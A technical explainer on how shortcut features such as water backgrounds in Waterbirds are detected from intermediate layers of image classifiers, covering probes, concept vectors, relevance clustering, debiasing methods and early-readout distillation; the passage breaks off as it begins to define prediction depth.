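# Detecting shortcut features from the intermediate layers of image classifiers

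## Shortcuts, network layers and distillation

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". Nearly all are now neural networks, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. A label names the class but doesn't specify which part of the picture matters, so if most photographs of ducks show water, a network can score well on ducks by detecting water. Water is then a *shortcut feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere (many papers call it a spurious feature). The shape of the bird is a *core feature* because it defines the class and keeps predicting the label when the scenery changes.

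One way to look for shortcuts is to try to predict the label from the activations of an intermediate layer. Researchers disagree about what information these earlier layers contain, and they want to know whether such predictions can help train small networks that avoid the shortcut.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a library of scene photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

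In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the other background. In the test set and the validation set used to choose settings, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on background alone does no better than chance on these sets.

A *group* is the set of images that share the same label and shortcut value, so Waterbirds has four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) lists all four counts but swaps both the birds and the backgrounds, so the 3,498 landbirds on land appear as waterbirds on water. The 95/5 rule and the figure of 56 show which count belongs to which group.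 The last column below comes from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which trained a 50-layer network in the ordinary way and tested it on each group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
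| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.3% for this network. The average weights each group by its share of the training set: 0.730 × 99.3 + 0.220 × 96.3 + 0.038 × 73.3 + 0.012 × 72.6 ≈ 97.3. (With the swapped counts it comes to 95.8, one more sign that the printed names are wrong.) The average would still be 96.5% if the network had misclassified every waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%.

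This is why papers in the area report *worst-group accuracy* (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

WGA = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g ÷ images in g)

It is 72.6% for the network in the table and zero for the background-only classifier. The groups at risk are the *minority groups*, which are rare in training and in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Here they are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

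Worst-group accuracy (WGA) varies much more than average accuracy. The ordinarily trained network of Sagawa and colleagues also averaged 97.3%, but its WGA was 60.0%. Conference slides for the same work (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) give its error rates: 40% for waterbirds on land, 21% for landbirds on water, 5% for waterbirds on water and 0.4% for landbirds on land. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, without learning to recognise new waterbirds on land reliably.

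CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a less artificial case because the shortcut was not pasted into the images. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. The 162,770 training images show 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. (Tiwari and colleagues print 138 for the blond men, but only the 1,387 given by Sagawa and colleagues matches the total.) With ordinary training, Liu and colleagues got 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% on blond men.

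In CelebA, being male predicts hair colour better than being female does. Only 2% of the men are blond, so knowing that someone is a man nearly determines the label, whereas about three quarters of the women are also not blond. We would therefore expect models to do badly on blond men and lose little accuracy on non-blond women, and the score on non-blond women was indeed 95.1%. Tiwari and Shenoy (2024), in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias*, report that models typically do worst on non-blond women, which does not fit these figures.

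### Layers, blocks and stages

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new array. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the weights form small filters, often 3×3, and the layer applies every filter at every position in its input. Each filter produces a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The first layer works on pixels, and each later layer works on the maps from the layer before it. A value deep in the network therefore depends on a larger patch of the picture than a value near the start.

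The last layer of the network is a linear classifier. For each class, it computes a *logit*, which is a weighted sum of the outputs of the *penultimate layer*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Every layer before the penultimate one is an *intermediate layer*.

The image experiments of Sagawa, Liu and Tiwari and their colleagues all use ResNets, a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. They had noticed that stacking more layers onto a conventional network could make it worse even on its own training data. Their remedy was the residual block, which computes

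y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F stands for two or three convolutional layers. The block only has to learn a change to its input. If no change is useful, training can push the weights in F towards zero and the input passes through. For anyone who reads out the layers this has a consequence: a block's output includes its input as one of two terms, so readings from neighbouring blocks are bound to overlap.

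Blocks that work at the same resolution form a stage. He and colleagues call the first layer conv1 and the stages conv2_x to conv5_x. Later papers, including that of Tiwari and colleagues, number the stages 1 to 4. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are named for their number of layers with weights, counting conv1 and the final classifier, and they divide those layers up differently.

| Stage | Name in He and colleagues | Map size | ResNet-18: blocks | Layers passed by end of stage | ResNet-50: blocks | Layers passed by end of stage |
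|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv2_x | 56 × 56 | 2 | 5 of 18 | 3 | 10 of 50 |
| 2 | conv3_x | 28 × 28 | 2 | 9 of 18 | 4 | 22 of 50 |
| 3 | conv4_x | 14 × 14 | 2 | 13 of 18 | 6 | 40 of 50 |
| 4 | conv5_x | 7 × 7 | 2 | 17 of 18 | 3 | 49 of 50 |

After stage 4, the network averages each feature map over its 49 positions. The resulting 512 numbers in ResNet-18, or 2,048 in ResNet-50, are the penultimate layer's output.

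The table also shows that "early" has no fixed meaning, so a depth means little unless the specific layer and the total number of layers are known. Tiwari and colleagues consider early readouts (predictions of the label from an early layer) at the end of stage 1, 2 or 3 of a ResNet-18. Stage 3 ends after 13 of the 18 layers, well past the middle, and in a ResNet-50 it ends four fifths of the way through. Reading after every block gives 8 possible positions in a ResNet-18 and 16 in a ResNet-50, and many other architectures have no such stages.

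The word "early" can also be confusing because it can refer to time. Early stopping means ending training after few passes through the data and is unrelated to a layer's position.

### Ordinary training and two remedies

Deep networks tend to learn simple features early in training, even weakly predictive ones, and to keep relying on them over more complex features that would predict better. Tiwari and Shenoy, like others in the field, call this *simplicity bias*.

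Ordinary training does little to counteract it. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), and it adjusts the weights so as to make the average loss as small as possible:

ERM: minimise (1/n) × sum of the losses on all n training images

The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land contribute 56 of the 4,795 terms in the summed loss, so doing badly on them raises the total only a little.

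*GroupDRO*, the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test, replaces the average over images with the worst average over groups:

GroupDRO: minimise the maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight. This requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to know what the shortcut is and mark it in every image.

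Even with group labels, GroupDRO failed at first. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves almost nothing for the new objective to improve. On CelebA, GroupDRO with standard settings reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 41.1%, the same as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues got it to work by preventing a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. Their best-tuned versions reached a WGA of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. The penalty does not help on its own. ERM with the same strong penalty dropped to 21.3% on Waterbirds, because a network that cannot fit every image and is trained only on the average loss loses accuracy on the rare group first.

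Liu and colleagues designed *Just Train Twice* (JTT) to avoid using group labels in training. JTT trains a first network by ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data with those images repeated (100 times for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA). Liu and colleagues assume that a network stopped early has learned little besides the shortcut, so its errors point to the images on which the shortcut fails.

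The assumption mostly held on Waterbirds, where the list of errors contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, though they made up only 19.1% of the list. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell to 93.3% and 88.0%, respectively.

However, JTT still uses some group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings by WGA on a validation set with known groups. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, WGA was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled Waterbirds images worked about as well as the full set.

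### Teachers and students

All of this concerns the training of one network on labelled data. In practice people often want a small network that is cheap to run, and a common way to get one is *knowledge distillation*: they first train a large network, the teacher, and then train a small one, the student, to match it. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, use a ResNet-50 that they trained with GroupDRO as the teacher and a ResNet-18 as the student. The usual loss, summed over the training images, has two parts:

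student loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × teacher-matching loss

The cross-entropy is large when the student gives the true class a low probability. The teacher-matching loss is τ² times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they agree. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two losses. Training is plain ERM when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 the student is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities, without using the labels.

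The τ is the *temperature*. Before the two networks are compared, their logits are divided by τ, which makes the probabilities less extreme. If a teacher's logits are 4 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird", its probabilities at τ = 1 are 98.2% and 1.8%, which is close to a bare label. At τ = 4 the logits become 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 73.1% and 26.9%. These softer targets make it easier for the student to learn how the teacher's confidence varies between images, information that a label doesn't contain. Softening also shrinks the training signal, and the factor τ² compensates for this.

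The choice of λ substantially affects accuracy on minority groups. With a Waterbirds teacher at 91.4% WGA, Tiwari and colleagues trained one student to 67.9% with λ = 0.5 and another to 84.9% with λ = 1. A plausible explanation is that the shortcut matches the label in 95% of the training set, so the cross-entropy term encourages the student to use the shortcut and counteracts what it learns from the teacher.

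Even the better student did worse than its teacher, as might be expected. A student that closely matches its teacher will repeat the teacher's errors on minority groups, and it may add errors of its own. The distillation loss is again a sum over training images, of which waterbirds on land make up the same 1.2%, so a network with less capacity can come close to its teacher on nearly all of them by using the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) cites five studies in which distillation hurt minority groups, and *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) adds that a student may amplify any bias left in a partly debiased teacher.

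A good teacher is therefore not enough, and group labels are expensive. This is why the intermediate layers are of interest. What can one learn about a shortcut from a network's earlier layers? And does that knowledge help to build a small model that does well on every group, including waterbirds in a forest?

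## How an intermediate layer is read

An intermediate layer outputs an array of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need a method for detecting shortcuts from them. Some methods flag individual images on which a shortcut may be at work. Others identify a feature, such as water, and show that the layer carries information about it. This does not prove that the network relies on the feature, so researchers usually also need to change the feature and check whether the prediction changes.

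### Linear probes

The simplest method is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They freeze a trained network, run labelled images through it and record the output of one layer. They then fit a linear classifier that predicts the class from that output alone:

class probabilities from layer k = softmax(W h_k + b)

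Here h_k is the layer's output for one image, W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one offset per class. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss by adjusting only W and b, so training the probe does not change the layer. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Early layers output too many values to probe directly. In Inception v3, the first few layers produce a few million values per image. A probe with a weight for every value and class would take up gigabytes and could memorise its training images. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each feature map into a single number, so a layer with 256 maps gives 256 numbers. Pooling discards a pattern's position in the image, which probably matters little for a shortcut like water but more for one that always appears in the same corner.

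They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, where random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

| Probe at the end of | Layers passed | Feature maps | Probe error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10 of 50 | 256 | 88% |
| Stage 2 | 22 of 50 | 512 | 76% |
| Stage 3 | 40 of 50 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Stage 4 | 49 of 50 | 2,048 | 31% |

The probe's error fell at every one of the 16 blocks except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. Part of the fall may come from the increase in the number of maps, since a probe with 2,048 inputs can use more features than one with 256. But this can't explain the whole fall, because all six blocks of stage 3 output 1,024 maps and the error still fell from 77% after the first to 51% after the last.

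Deeper layers give better readings, even though a layer can't add any information about the picture to what it receives, because they present information about the class in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. In an early layer, the same information may sit in combinations of values that no weighted sum can separate, so a bad probe result doesn't show that the information is missing. A good result doesn't show that the network has learned anything, either. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network with random weights, using the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the error still dropped from 8% to 2%.

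A label probe can flag images that a shortcut may have affected, but it does not identify the shortcut. Suppose that a probe after stage 1 of a ResNet-18 (5 of 18 layers) classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird. With enough flagged images, a person may notice that they all show ducks away from water. But the probe outputs only class probabilities, and a blurred photograph, a wrong label or an unusual species could produce the same mistake. The same limit applies to finer measures, such as the probe's confidence margin (how far the top class leads the second) or the depth from which probe predictions agree with the network's final prediction. The probe also learns from labelled images, so if its training data contain the shortcut, it may learn to use the water even where the network's own classifier makes little use of it.

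### Auxiliary networks

Like a probe, an auxiliary network branches off from an intermediate layer and predicts the label. It has nonlinear layers of its own, so it can use information that a weighted sum cannot. However, its training is not convex, which is one reason Alain and Bengio held off on probes with several layers. It is also harder to tell how much of the result was already in the layer and how much the auxiliary network computed.

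Researchers can use such a readout network while the main network is still training. Each training step changes the intermediate layer's weights, so a readout fitted during the second pass through the data may be out of date by the tenth. To keep it current, researchers can train both networks side by side or refit the readout every few passes. Either method gives them an updated list of flagged images as training continues.

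Reading layers during training can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the loss. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed its first half. The network trained successfully, but linear probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

If the auxiliary network's errors are blocked from flowing back into the main network, it only measures, as a probe does. Inception v3's auxiliary branch has no such block, so it also helps train the layers beneath it. Alain and Bengio found that this branch slightly outperformed the main output early in training. Such a branch pushes an intermediate layer towards whatever predicts the label soonest, which could well be the background on a dataset like Waterbirds.

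### Concept activation vectors

A probe need not predict the class. If someone already suspects a feature, they can train the probe to tell pictures with the feature from pictures without it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, built a test called TCAV on this idea, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It works as follows:

1. Collect example pictures of the feature, or "concept", and a set of random pictures. For one of their tests, 30 examples per concept were enough.
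2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at layer l.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV), and it points towards the pictures with the concept.
4. For each image x of class k, compute how fast the logit of class k changes when the activations move a little way along v:

S(x) = ∇h_k(f_l(x)) · v

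5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of class-k images for which S(x) is positive.

In the formula, f_l(x) stands for the activations at layer l and h_k for the rest of the network, from layer l up to the logit. If v represents water and the class is "waterbird", a score of 0.9 means that shifting the activations slightly towards water would raise the waterbird logit for 90% of the waterbird images. The score counts only whether the logit rises, not by how much, so it doesn't show that water accounts for 90% of the decision.

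Even a set of pictures with nothing in common yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard vectors whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

They also tested the method on networks whose reliance on captions they could measure. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see what it relied on. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, but for cucumbers, some relied on the caption. The TCAV scores followed this pattern closely. Fifty people were instead shown saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect the output. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only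 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The choice of layer affects the vector. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers detected simple concepts such as colours accurately at every depth, while their accuracy for objects and people improved in later layers. Users mostly choose a deeper layer, although *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that shallower layers may represent some concepts better.

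A bigger worry is that the vector may not represent the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50, at the first block of stage 4 (43 of 50 layers). For "horse", for example, they trained an ordinary concept probe and collected the pictures without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second probe to detect those mistakes, so its training set contained no horses. On new pictures, the second kind of probe detected the real object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first kind and 50% for guessing. The two vectors were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Much of the "horse" vector presumably represents the scenery in which people photograph horses.

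Shortcuts make this worse, since a shortcut always comes mixed up with the class. Take the Waterbirds training set and compute the simplest concept vector, the average activation of the pictures with water minus the average of those without. Of the 1,241 pictures with water, 1,057 show waterbirds (85%). Of the 3,554 without, 56 do (1.6%). If bird and background contribute additively to the activations, then

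"water" vector = effect of water + 0.84 × effect of waterbird

A high TCAV score for this vector would be poor evidence that the network relies on water. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that vectors based on averages (pattern CAVs) are more robust to noise than those from a linear classifier, but noise is not the problem here. Using equal numbers of each bird on each background would reduce the 0.84 to zero, but choosing such examples requires group labels, though only for a small set of pictures.

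### Clustering, for shortcuts that nobody suspects

TCAV is no help with a shortcut that nobody has thought of. For that case Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer.) SpRAy starts from *relevance*, a measure of how much each part of the network contributed to one prediction. The calculation begins with the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer:

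R_i = sum over j of R_j × (contribution of i to j ÷ all contributions to j)

where i is a neuron and j runs over the neurons it feeds into. The relevances in each layer add up to the output score, and at the pixels they form a heatmap. SpRAy computes heatmaps for many images of one class, shrinks them to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, a method that also indicates how clearly the groups separate. A person then looks at the groups.

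Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted heatmaps for the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs, into four groups. One group centred on horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two centred on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag, which had previously gone unnoticed. The groups alone did not prove that the classifier needed the tag, so the researchers cut it out of horse pictures, and the score for "horse" dropped markedly. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

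This classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. A deep network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and its output hardly changed when the tag was removed. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes, the padding at the edges of the picture. People had missed this when checking the heatmaps by hand, and SpRAy later revealed it.

In this form, SpRAy clusters the relevance values of pixels, and it works best when the shortcut is in roughly the same place in every image. The backward pass also computes a relevance value for every neuron in the intermediate layers, so one can cluster those values instead. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) includes this analysis in a repeating cycle of finding suspicious clusters or neurons, modelling the artefact behind them with a concept vector, correcting the network, and testing it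 again.

Pahde and colleagues also found a shortcut that SpRAy clustering missed, in networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays. Radiologists put a lead letter "L" on the X-rays, and because the dataset shows all hands at a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand. The networks had learned to use the letter's size. Pahde and colleagues discovered this by inspecting which image parts made individual neurons relevant.

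*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) directly compares pixels with an intermediate layer, the end of stage 3 (40 of 50 layers) in a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Among the melanoma images, the pixel heatmaps formed a cluster for the dark circle that a microscope leaves around the picture, but images with rulers were scattered. Clustering the relevances at stage 3 grouped the ruler images too. A ruler can lie anywhere and at any angle, so pixel positions are of little use for finding it.

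No single layer worked best for every artefact. Concept vectors from late layers could pick out chest X-rays with pacemakers, but those from early layers could not. Middle layers were better for locating a timestamp within an image, while earlier layers were better for locating the microscope circle. Clustering can also fail when a shortcut is too common to look like an outlier, as happened with the planted timestamp. The same would probably happen with the Waterbirds dataset, where the outliers would be the waterbirds on land.

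*Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters plain activations instead of relevances and records which cluster an image falls into at each successive layer. The test images had a coloured patch, mostly red for cats and blue for dogs. Averaged over paths, the majority class made up 96% of the images that shared a path, a purity of 0.96. With random patch colours the purity fell to 0.54, close to chance for two classes, so the paths had mostly grouped images by patch colour.

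### Decodable information need not be used

If a probe can predict from a layer's output whether a picture contains water, that output must differ in some way between pictures with and without water. But the network may not use this difference to make its decision. The probe may have learned to detect water itself, or later layers may discard the information.

Hewitt and Liang dealt with the probe's own contribution in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models. In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label, and the same kind of probe has to learn these labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives their measure in this form:

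selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is low, the probe can learn almost anything, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the information in a layer never helps a probe predict random labels. A probe that contributed little of its own, according to other tests, scored 74% on a control task, presumably because the layer encoded which word it was processing. An image version might give each bird species a random label, and the same objection would apply because a layer may well encode the species.

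Even if a probe is highly selective, the network may not use the information the probe reads. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example with FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, which the experimenters coloured in ten colours. When they assigned the colours at random, colour did not help classify the clothing, yet a linear probe could still read it from the network's intermediate activations. The input pixels contain the colour, and ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to remove it.

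Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested this with a planted medical shortcut. They trained ten VGG-16 networks (16 layers with weights) on ISIC 2019, with a microscope lens pasted into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. The 0% network was trained without the lens, so it can't have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma. They examined this network with sets of pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total across 18 candidate concepts, although the network stayed the same. The lens also scored high with concept vectors.

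Their own method, ICON, considers all candidate concepts together with the class label and divides up the variance of a layer's activations:

shares of the concepts + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

Early layers encoded the lens both in the clean network and in a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma pictures. In the clean network, the lens faded from the fourth layer before the output onwards (the earliest layer plotted is 17 before the output) and was below 1% in the last two layers. In the other network, it persisted up to the logits. Someone who looked only at an early layer could easily have mistaken the clean network for one with a shortcut.

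Where concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variance to the one that contributes most. This bias reduces false alarms, but it might hide a shortcut that the network uses alongside a stronger, correlated feature. Rane and colleagues advise confirming ICON's results with separate tests, and they did so for a network meant to detect binge drinking from brain scans. ICON had pointed to sex as the shortcut. When they retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, with chance at 50%.

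Scores based on concept vectors can also mislead. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10 percentage points. As a classifier comes to rely on the block, scores for the real concepts in the picture should fall. But with one CAV-based method on CelebA, the average score rose sharply at 100%, where the classifier no longer worked on images without the block.

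### Removing a direction

Editing the picture, as with the Ferrari, gives the clearest proof of use, but it requires a feature that someone can cut out or paste in. The alternative is to edit the activations. The method that Pahde and colleagues call p-ClArC changes the activations a at a chosen layer to

a′ = a + γv

where v is the artefact's concept vector. It sets γ separately for each image, so that the activation along v equals the average for images without the artefact. If predictions change, the network was relying on something in that direction. With a mixed vector like the "water" one above, that something could partly be the bird.

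Pahde and colleagues added a line of text to 10% of the melanoma training images in ISIC 2019 and trained a ResNet-18. They tested it on the original test images and on copies that all carried the text. They also tried several corrections, choosing the layer for each concept-vector method based on validation results.

| Correction | Where it acts | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, text in every image |
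|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5% | 35.6% |
| Remove the text direction (p-ClArC) | Stage 2 (9 of 18 layers) | 89.1% | 34.4% |
| Add the direction to all images in fine-tuning (a-ClArC) | Stage 3 (13 of 18 layers) | 88.9% | 45.3% |
| Penalise sensitivity to the text's pixels (RRR) | Input image | 84.8% | 75.7% |

The first row shows that the network relied on the text, since adding it caused a 54-point drop. But removing the text direction at stage 2 didn't help, and neither did removing it from a VGG-16 (19.1% before and after) or an EfficientNet-B0 (30.2% before, 29.8% after). So a network may still rely on a shortcut even if removing the shortcut's direction doesn't help. The vector may have missed part of the signal, or the layer may have also encoded the text along other directions or nonlinearly.

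In 2025, Pahde and colleagues described a more selective version, which removes the direction only from images that appear to contain the artefact. For a ResNet-50, with a planted microscope circle as the artefact, they report 87% accuracy on clean images after this correction and 60% on images with the circle, so much of the shortcut's effect remained.

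## The view that early layers expose the shortcut

All of these corrections require someone to know the shortcut already. Tiwari and colleagues claim that early layers can reveal it without that knowledge. They reason that networks prefer simple features, which need little computation and so appear in the first few layers, and that shortcuts are usually simple. A label predicted from an early layer should then depend mostly on the shortcut and be wrong where the shortcut is associated with the wrong label. On Waterbirds, the errors would include the waterbirds on land, even though nobody had labelled the backgrounds.

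### Why simple features should appear early

The preference for simple features has the most evidence behind it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

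Shah and colleagues generated examples with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training networks on these examples, they shuffled the values of some features to remove their information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the 5-slab features did not affect their performance, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slabs.

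An image version gave the same result. Each picture joined a handwritten 0 to a photo of a car or a handwritten 1 to a photo of a truck. Four standard networks, including a ResNet-50, used only the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

The bias can lower accuracy even if conditions never change. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every slab feature allowed 100%. Networks of six different sizes still relied on the linear feature alone and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data.

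These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used such data because features are easier to define there. Their own result is more rigorous but covers only networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues also hypothesized that shortcuts are simple, and researchers still start from this hypothesis. For example, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies cases where the shortcut predicts the training labels less well than the core feature but is easier to learn.

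None of this shows where in a network the simple feature sits. For that, Tiwari and colleagues cite *What shapes feature representations?*, in which Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used linear probes to decode features from networks before and after training. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In untrained networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape. In two layers of AlexNet, shape even became harder to decode than it had been before training. Between shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. In both pairs, training favoured the feature that was easier to decode from the untrained networks.

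Hermann and Lampinen also used strings of 32 zeros and ones to test whether a network can rely more on an easier feature than on a more reliable one. The harder feature, which required an exclusive-or computation, matched the label 90% of the time. A small five-layer network relied more on the easier feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

However, they probed only the upper layers, namely the output of stage 4 in ResNet-50 (after 49 of 50 layers) and layers 5 to 7 of 8 in AlexNet. Their results support the claim that networks prefer easily decoded features, but they did not test whether those features appear in early layers. The texture result also fits poorly with a loose reading of "simple" as "detectable by an early layer". A patch of at most 10 × 10 pixels was enough to tell the textures apart, so an early layer could have responded to them, yet networks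 favoured texture least.

### What early readouts get wrong

Tiwari and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA, each for one epoch (one pass through the data), and then fitted a linear probe to each layer. The probes on the earlier layers misclassified nearly all minority images. The error rate on these images dropped sharply at the final layer, even after so little training. A method such as Just Train Twice (JTT), which collects only the network's final errors, would therefore miss many minority images.

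The probes were also more confident when they misclassified minority images than when they misclassified others. Tiwari and colleagues measured this with the *confidence margin*:

confidence margin = highest class probability − second-highest class probability

Suppose a probe gives a duck in a forest a probability of 0.93 for "landbird" and 0.07 for "waterbird", a margin of 0.86. If it gives a blurred sparrow 0.55 for "waterbird" and 0.45 for "landbird", the margin is only 0.10. Both predictions are wrong, but the first is the kind of mistake we would expect from a probe that has learned to use the background. On average, errors on minority-group images had larger margins than other errors, and the difference was largest in the earlier layers.

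The margins are better evidence than the recall, because unequal class sizes can also produce high recall. About 85% of the CelebA training images show non-blond people. A probe that always answered "non-blond" would misclassify all 1,387 blond men, giving a recall of 100%. But its margin would be the same on every image, so it could not produce the gap that Tiwari and colleagues found. On Waterbirds, a probe that always answered "landbird" would misclassify every waterbird on land but classify every landbird on water correctly.

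High recall also means little if the list of errors is very long. Tiwari and colleagues put the precision at about 10–20%, meaning that only this share of the misclassified images came from a "worst group", their term for any group in which the shortcut conflicts with the label. Waterbirds has 184 + 56 = 240 such training images. A list that contains them all would have this many entries:

240 ÷ 0.20 = 1,200, or 240 ÷ 0.10 = 2,400

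That is between a quarter and half of the training set. Minority images make up 5% of the set, so the list raises their share two- to fourfold. JTT's error list, by comparison, had only about 260 entries. (If the 10–20% refers only to the 56 waterbirds on land, the early readouts' list shrinks to between 280 and 560 entries, and the landbirds on water account for many of the supposed false alarms.)

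Because the precision is low, Tiwari and colleagues use the margin to weight the errors when they train a student. Suppose 240 minority errors have an average margin of 0.8 and 1,360 other errors have an average margin of 0.2. The minority images then make up 15% of the list but 41% of the total margin. Weighting can work despite many false alarms, as long as they get small weights. A person looking through the list for the shortcut would still have to discard many ordinary pictures, though sorting by margin would help.

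These errors do not establish Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that early readouts indicate how much the *network* depends on the shortcut. The readouts are ordinary probes trained on the original data, so they may use the water even if the network's later layers ignore it, much as early layers encoded the microscope lens in a network trained without it. Early errors therefore show that the data contain a shortcut that is easy to learn, but not that the finished network uses it. This may still be enough for choosing which images to emphasise in training.

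### The depth at which a prediction settles

Another measure of early reliance asks how many layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, call this number the *prediction depth*. They compute it as follows:

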